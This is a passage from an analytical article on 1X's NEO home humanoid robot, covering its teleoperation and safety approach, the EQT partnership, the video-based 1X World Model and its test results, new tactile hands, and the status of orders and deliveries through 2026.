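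These are decent protections against casual snooping, but they depend on the owner noticing within a day that something private happened in front of the robot. A visiting friend or a child gets no notification. 1X also loses some of the variety it wants because of these controls. If many owners keep NEO out of the bathroom, the fleet will learn very little about cleaning one.

Some critics objected to the arrangement. In *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025), roboticist Christian Hubicki suggested that 1X was probably selling the robot early because it wanted the training data. On that view, customers pay $20,000 and also give the company valuable data. Daring Fireball was much harsher, calling NEO "nothing but a scam". It rejected the argument that remote-controlled work would lead to autonomy and predicted that the robot would never be autonomous enough to be practical.

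Børnich had already answered the milder criticism in August, when he said that the product was "incredibly early" and that managing expectations was the most important part of the launch. He said buyers were getting "a ticket to be part of this transformation" and would help teach a robot that was useful but had a lot of rough edges.

That is a reasonable offer to an enthusiast who understands it. But it fits badly with the term "consumer-ready", and someone who read only the launch announcement could have expected a more finished machine. Calling it a scam seems too strong, since 1X advertised the remote help. The method can also work, since Physical Intelligence's kitchen-cleaning robots had learned partly from human-controlled demonstrations. It was still unclear whether 1X could make it work with NEO, and how long its customers would have to wait.

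### Safety as a condition of learning

Under this plan, robots learn by trial and error in customers' homes, so they will make mistakes around the people who bought them. TBPN Digest gives the example of a robot that unloads a dishwasher and puts the knives in the wrong place in a home with children. Customers may accept an apology from a chatbot that gets a fact wrong, but they are unlikely to forgive a mistake that could injure a child.

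This is why Børnich treats NEO's body as part of the learning method. A heavy, rigid robot would need to be nearly perfect before it could practise around a family. NEO weighs 66 pounds, while EVE weighs 192, so at the same speed NEO carries about a third as much energy into a collision. Its motors pull on tendons, which lets the limbs give way when they hit something, and a soft polymer lattice covers the body.

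A soft body wouldn't prevent an injury if the robot left a knife in a drawer and a child opened it hours later. For mistakes like this, 1X has to rely on testing, operators and keeping the robot away from certain objects, as it did by ruling out cooking. So the robot can learn least from its own failures in the tasks where errors matter most.

Rare errors happen often in a fleet this large. If 10,000 robots each did 20 tasks a day, a dangerous mistake that happened once in a million tasks would occur about every five days. Nightly updates could spread a correction quickly, but they could also spread a new fault to every home at once.

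Some harmful behaviour looks just like a task done well. Børnich called the ageing mother's request for scotch the hardest case. A check for unsafe movements would miss the harm, since pouring scotch looks much like pouring apple juice. The robot would have to know who was asking and why it should refuse.

### The EQT agreement

In December 2025 1X announced a partnership with EQT, a Swedish investment firm whose venture fund had backed the company. They hoped to place up to 10,000 humanoids between 2026 and 2030 with businesses EQT owns, for uses including manufacturing, warehousing, logistics, facility operations and healthcare. The first pilots would take place in the United States in 2026.

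The number is a maximum, and each business would decide whether to take any robots. Private Equity Wire's *EQT to deploy 10,000 humanoid robots across portfolio companies* reports that EQT had negotiated discounts but wasn't buying the robots itself.

The deal seems to depart from the home-first view that Børnich defended four months earlier. Szkutak (2025), in *1X struck a deal to send its ‘home’ humanoids to factories*, called it "quite a different use case" and suggested that industrial customers were easier to sell to.

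1X said the partnership would focus on robots "working closely with humans". Børnich said it would bring humanoids "into the real economy" and show that they could improve productivity and safety. The company also described its robots as suitable for work "from homes to manufacturing floors", but these statements did not address Børnich's argument about data.

The agreement may not have changed the plan much. Ten thousand robots over five years is 2,000 a year, and Børnich had forecast that 1X's factory would be making them at a rate of more than 20,000 a year by the end of 2026. If home sales went as he hoped, most NEOs would still go to homes. Some of EQT's businesses might even suit his argument, since a robot in a nursing home would meet many people and get unusual requests. A NEO in a warehouse seems likely to learn little after its first week, so the reason to send one there was probably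 the income.

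## Learning from human video, and the count of robots in homes, 2026

In January 2026, less than three months after opening orders, 1X introduced a model that had learned many of its skills from video of people. In 1X's announcement, Børnich called it "the starting point" of NEO's ability to teach itself nearly anything an owner asks for. He then built a factory and a research lab based on this idea, but customers were still waiting for their robots in November.

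### From a generated video to a movement

Many robot models, including π0.5, output movements directly. The 1X World Model (1X, 2026) generates a video first. From the owner's request and a picture from NEO's camera, a video generator with 14 billion parameters produces five seconds of footage in which NEO does what the owner asked. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, then calculates which movements would take NEO from one frame of that footage to a later one, and the robot performs them.

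If NEO is asked to open a sliding door, the generated clip shows its hand reaching the handle and pulling sideways. The inverse dynamics model takes two frames that are eight frames apart, estimates how far away everything is in each, and converts the difference into joint movements. It repeats this along the whole clip and averages the overlapping results so that the arm moves smoothly. The system can also reject clips that require movements NEO can't make.

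| Network and stage | Training data | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Video generator, start | Web-scale video | How people and objects move |
| Video generator, middle | 900 hours of egocentric human video | How handling things looks to the person doing it |
| Video generator, end | 70 hours of robot data, 98.5% of it picking and placing | What NEO looks like and how it moves |
| Inverse dynamics model | 400 hours of robot data, including random movements | Which movement causes which change in the picture |

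Jang, who left 1X that month, wrote that the company had bet on video models because what they learn is not too different from what a robot needs to learn. On that view, the models had already learned most of what NEO needed from video on the web, and NEO's own data only had to adapt them to its body.

1X stressed that the model needed no large store of robot data. That is fair, but the model still used 400 hours, about as much as Physical Intelligence's robots recorded in real homes for π0.5. However, 1X could use aimless movement, which is much easier to collect than skilled demonstrations and doesn't have to be recorded in people's homes.

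### What NEO could do in the tests

1X ran each of its main tasks 30 times. Only one, grabbing chips, resembled NEO's own training data. The others included ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. 1X reported stable success rates across different kinds of movement, but said pouring and drawing remained difficult.

In a separate test, NEO tried to pull a tissue from a box. It succeeded 30% of the time when the model generated one video, and 45% when the model generated eight and the robot acted on the best. 1X took this as a sign that using more computation when the robot acts could make it more reliable.

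The evidence for that is weak. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 45%, so this test probably used a different number of attempts. With 20 attempts each, the result would be six successes against nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gain is also smaller than it could have been. If each video had an independent 30% chance of working and the selection were perfect, at least one of the eight would work about 94% of the time. Either the good video was hard to recognise, or the same problem ruined most of them. One such problem, according to 1X, is that the model often misjudges depth, so the hand in the video closes on the tissue while the real hand stops short or goes too far.

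The robot was also slow. For every five seconds of action, generating the video took 11 seconds on several processors and extracting the movements took another second. A one-minute chore would need 12 clips and, if NEO paused to do this before each one, would take almost three and a half minutes. The bigger problem is that NEO can't change its plan during a clip, so if a cup starts to slip early in a clip, the robot continues the planned movement.

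1X also tested which training data mattered by training one version of the model without the egocentric video and another with neither that video nor the detailed captions written by a vision-language model. Human judges reviewed videos from three sets of 500 starting scenes. The captions helped in all three sets. The egocentric video helped with new tasks and unfamiliar objects, but it made no difference or did slight harm for the picking and placing that NEO already knew. On the real robot, only the full version succeeded in scrubbing a dish.

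This is good evidence for Børnich's belief in variety, and better than anything 1X published about EVE. NEO's own data contained almost nothing but picking and placing, so its ability to do other tasks had to come from elsewhere. But 1X ran the comparison itself, without blind evaluation, and repeated each task in the same setting. Ironing a shirt in one room shows that a robot can attempt a new task, but not that it can do so in another house.

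### Børnich's objection to internet video, revisited

Five months earlier, Børnich had argued that internet video leaves out what the person wanted and what commands they sent to their muscles. The new model fills in both, using the captions for the goal and the inverse dynamics model for the movements. These are guesses, but they are accurate enough for a robot to open a door.

NEO learned its first new skills from recordings of people, without having to live in anyone's home. That counts against the stronger statements Børnich made in 2025, but less against his plan, since he had always said that internet data was useful for getting a robot started. He thought video couldn't supply a robot's experience of its own attempts, and the January model still lacked that experience.

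1X still plans to supply it through the learning loop, which can start only once a robot sometimes succeeds. If NEO pulls out a tissue three times in ten, the company has three good attempts to train on. This is why 1X wrote that it needed only "nonzero success across a broad set of tasks", not perfect performance.

This self-improvement stage is the part that needs homes, and 1X does not appear to have published a result showing that it works. 1X announced that NEO was "starting to learn on its own", but soon clarified that the robot doesn't learn a new task right away, according to TechCrunch's *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn*. In mid-August, the January model was still the newest entry on 1X's research page.

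The nearest thing to an example came in April, when 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) described robots collecting data and using the world model to learn jobs such as stocking parts for technicians. 1X gave no success rates. This was the company's first account of such learning in practice, and it was set in a factory, which is a little awkward for Børnich's view that robots must learn by living among people.

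### More robots and fewer operators

The January model changed what Børnich said was holding robots back. 1X argued that if a robot's body is close enough to a human one, skills carry over from human video, and the robot can collect the rest by itself. The company said, "What the model can visualize, NEO usually can do." Progress would then depend on how many robots were out in the world rather than on how fast operators could work. When the factory opened, Børnich told The Robot Report that "more robots mean the fastest path to physical AI".

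The claim about the body is plausible. NEO managed some two-handed tasks and some that involved touching people, such as brushing hair, even though its robot data contained neither kind. A gripper on a rigid arm would have trouble copying a person doing either. But 1X didn't try the same model on a less humanlike robot, so nobody knows how much the body contributed.

A rival model from Runway, an American company known for its video generators, raises some doubt about whether robots need a human shape to learn from video. Runway trained the model, Praxis-1, mainly on video filmed from a third person's viewpoint instead of on teleoperated demonstrations, according to the French news site Le Fil Robotique in *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026). The launch partners included one maker of legged humanoids, but also a maker of six-jointed industrial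 arms and a company with a two-armed packing station, the site reported in *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026). This mix shows that Runway doesn't expect learning from video to require a human shape, though it doesn't show that the model works well on the partners' machines.

A more obvious problem with the claim about numbers is that robots differ in how much they learn. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub. The reported market shares imply that AGIBOT, the market leader, shipped about 14,000 of them. If the number of robots were what mattered, AGIBOT would be far ahead of 1X. But theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter, and a robot that waves at visitors all day is in much the same position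 as EVE with its cup. Børnich would presumably agree, since his own argument is about variety, though his slogan about production doesn't mention that condition.

### The World Model Lab

In June 2026, 1X set up a research group, the 1X World Model Lab, to train its own video models from scratch. To lead the group, it hired Sam Sinha from Luma AI, which makes image and video generators. Børnich explained that "you can't fine-tune your way to AGI," as Koetsier reported in *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab*.

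Børnich argued that AI's big advances came from giving models the right data in the right order, first text, then images, then video. He thought it was a mistake to train a model on everything else and add robot data at the end through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Sinha called that approach "fundamentally broken" and said a model should see its most important data "from step zero".

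The January model was trained in the order Sinha was criticising, on web video first, human video next and NEO recordings last, and its success on new tasks is the best evidence 1X has published. The lab could still be right. A model trained mostly to produce convincing footage may never have had to learn exactly how far away a tissue is, and 70 hours of robot recordings at the end may be too little to teach it. 1X blamed the depth errors partly on earlier training with single-camera video. Training two models on the same data, one with the robot recordings mixed in from the start and one with them added at the end, would test this, but 1X hasn't published such a comparison.

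The order Børnich gave is also odd coming from him, because it starts with text, and in 2025 he had said that intelligence doesn't begin with language. He may only have been describing how the field developed, not recommending that a robot learn in that order.

The lab's approach makes the fleet more important. Seventy hours of robot data would have little effect on a training run that began with web-scale video, so a company that wants robot experience to shape the model from the beginning needs an enormous amount of it. 1X (2026) wrote that, with the factory running, the size of the fleet was "no longer the bottleneck", although no customer had a robot yet. The same announcement listed teleoperated data among the training data, five months after 1X had presented its model as a way past the limits of human operators. 1X apparently still needed the operators, at least for delicate work with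 the hands.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had already criticized this sort of training in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that video leaves out the most important thing, touch, which people largely rely on to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the relevant kind. He described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, even though they could still see it.

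Brooks also thought that AI's successes with speech and images were a poor guide here. Engineers had spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures before anyone trained a large network on them, and there is no comparable tradition for touch.

The January results fit his argument fairly well. Both of 1X's networks worked from images, and NEO had the most trouble with tasks such as pouring, which depends on feeling a container's weight shift, and drawing, which requires steady pressure on a pen. Poor depth perception could also explain some of those failures, so they don't prove his argument.

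1X had a partial answer in July 2026, when it announced new hands with 25 degrees of freedom, including three in each wrist. Sensors in the fingers measure how hard an object presses, where it touches, and whether it is starting to slip. According to 钟's *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (2026), NEO can feel that a grape is about to fall and support it from below instead of squeezing harder. In *NEO’s Hands* (2026), 1X said it aimed to "make data the only barrier to capabilities".

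Brooks was describing the same barrier. Sensors can record touch from now on, but they can't add it to the web video or to the 900 hours of people's hands at work, so 1X would have to collect touch data almost from nothing. This gives Børnich a better reason to want robots in homes than anything in the January results. If a model needs data on how a wet plate feels as it slips, something with sensors has to handle many wet plates to collect it.

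The hands have not yet shown this kind of learning. 钟, citing a WIRED interview, writes that engineers had programmed some of the movements in 1X's video beforehand or controlled them remotely. This account is secondhand, but it fits Vargas's (2026) view in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's impressive hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

### Collecting homes without sending robots

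Some companies think people can gather this experience more cheaply. Sunday Robotics, an American firm developing a home robot called Memo, pays people to do their chores while wearing a glove built to match Memo's hand. In November 2025 it said it had recordings from more than 500 homes and had trained its first model without any robot data. That month Generalist AI, another American company, said it had trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and other workplaces.

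This is the method Lin and colleagues used with their hand-held gripper, now applied on a far larger scale. A glove can be taken to a new house every day, while a $20,000 robot stays with the family that bought it, so it is hard to see how robots could collect such varied data as cheaply.

Børnich's fleet could still collect more data than Generalist. Ten thousand NEOs working 16 hours a day would pass Generalist's 270,000 hours before the end of the second day. But Generalist had its recordings in 2025, and a year later most of Børnich's fleet was still only planned.

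His better answer is that gloves, like video, leave out the robot's own mistakes. Gloves also can't record how a family reacts to a robot in the kitchen. A company might therefore use gloves to teach robots most household skills, and then need a modest number of robots to learn from their own errors. That would keep Børnich's learning loop but remove much of the reason for building such a large fleet so early.

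### Orders, robots built and robots delivered

1X says it took orders for 10,000 NEOs in the first five days, enough to fill a year's production capacity. In January, a spokesperson told TechCrunch only that orders had exceeded expectations. The $200 deposit is 1% of the price, so the orders show a lot of interest, but 1X can't tell from them how many people will pay the other $19,800.

Production started at the company's factory in Hayward, California, which had more than 200 workers by the end of April. 1X said that the factory and a second site, due to open later in the year in nearby San Carlos, would together be able to make up to 10,000 robots a year, and that capacity would rise to more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. In 2025 Børnich had forecast a rate of more than 20,000 a year by the end of 2026, more than double the 10,000 that 1X later gave.

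The best clue to Hayward's actual output, as distinct from its capacity, is that it had produced 17,000 motors by the end of April. 1X uses one motor for each degree of freedom in the hands, and each hand had 22 at the time. If the total includes the hand motors, it was enough for fewer than 400 robots, and probably a good deal fewer because the arms and legs need motors too.

Those robots went first to 1X's own staff, for development and for testing at home. This was later than Børnich had hoped. In June 2025, TBPN Digest reported a plan to have 100 NEOs in homes by the end of that year, but in April 2026 1X wrote that more of its employees still needed one. The company told customers that some would get their robots in 2026 and others later.

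In July, Dezeen reported in *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* that the first NEOs for households would have the new hands and ship that year. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and noted Børnich's promise to get it into homes by the end of the year. 1X does not appear to have announced a delivery to a paying customer by 5 December. It could still keep its promise by delivering a few robots before the end of the month, but so few would teach the model very little.

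It is harder to establish how much NEO does without help, because 1X has not published the share of chores it finishes without an operator. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as a $20,000 robot controlled by a person in a virtual reality headset. That is too sweeping, because NEO performed the January tasks by itself, although those were single actions lasting a few seconds. Koetsier's report describes one NEO that did something useful in a home setting without an operator. It put on *The Lord of the Rings* when someone asked it to choose a film, but it was only a head, which had been rejected at the factory for a defect.
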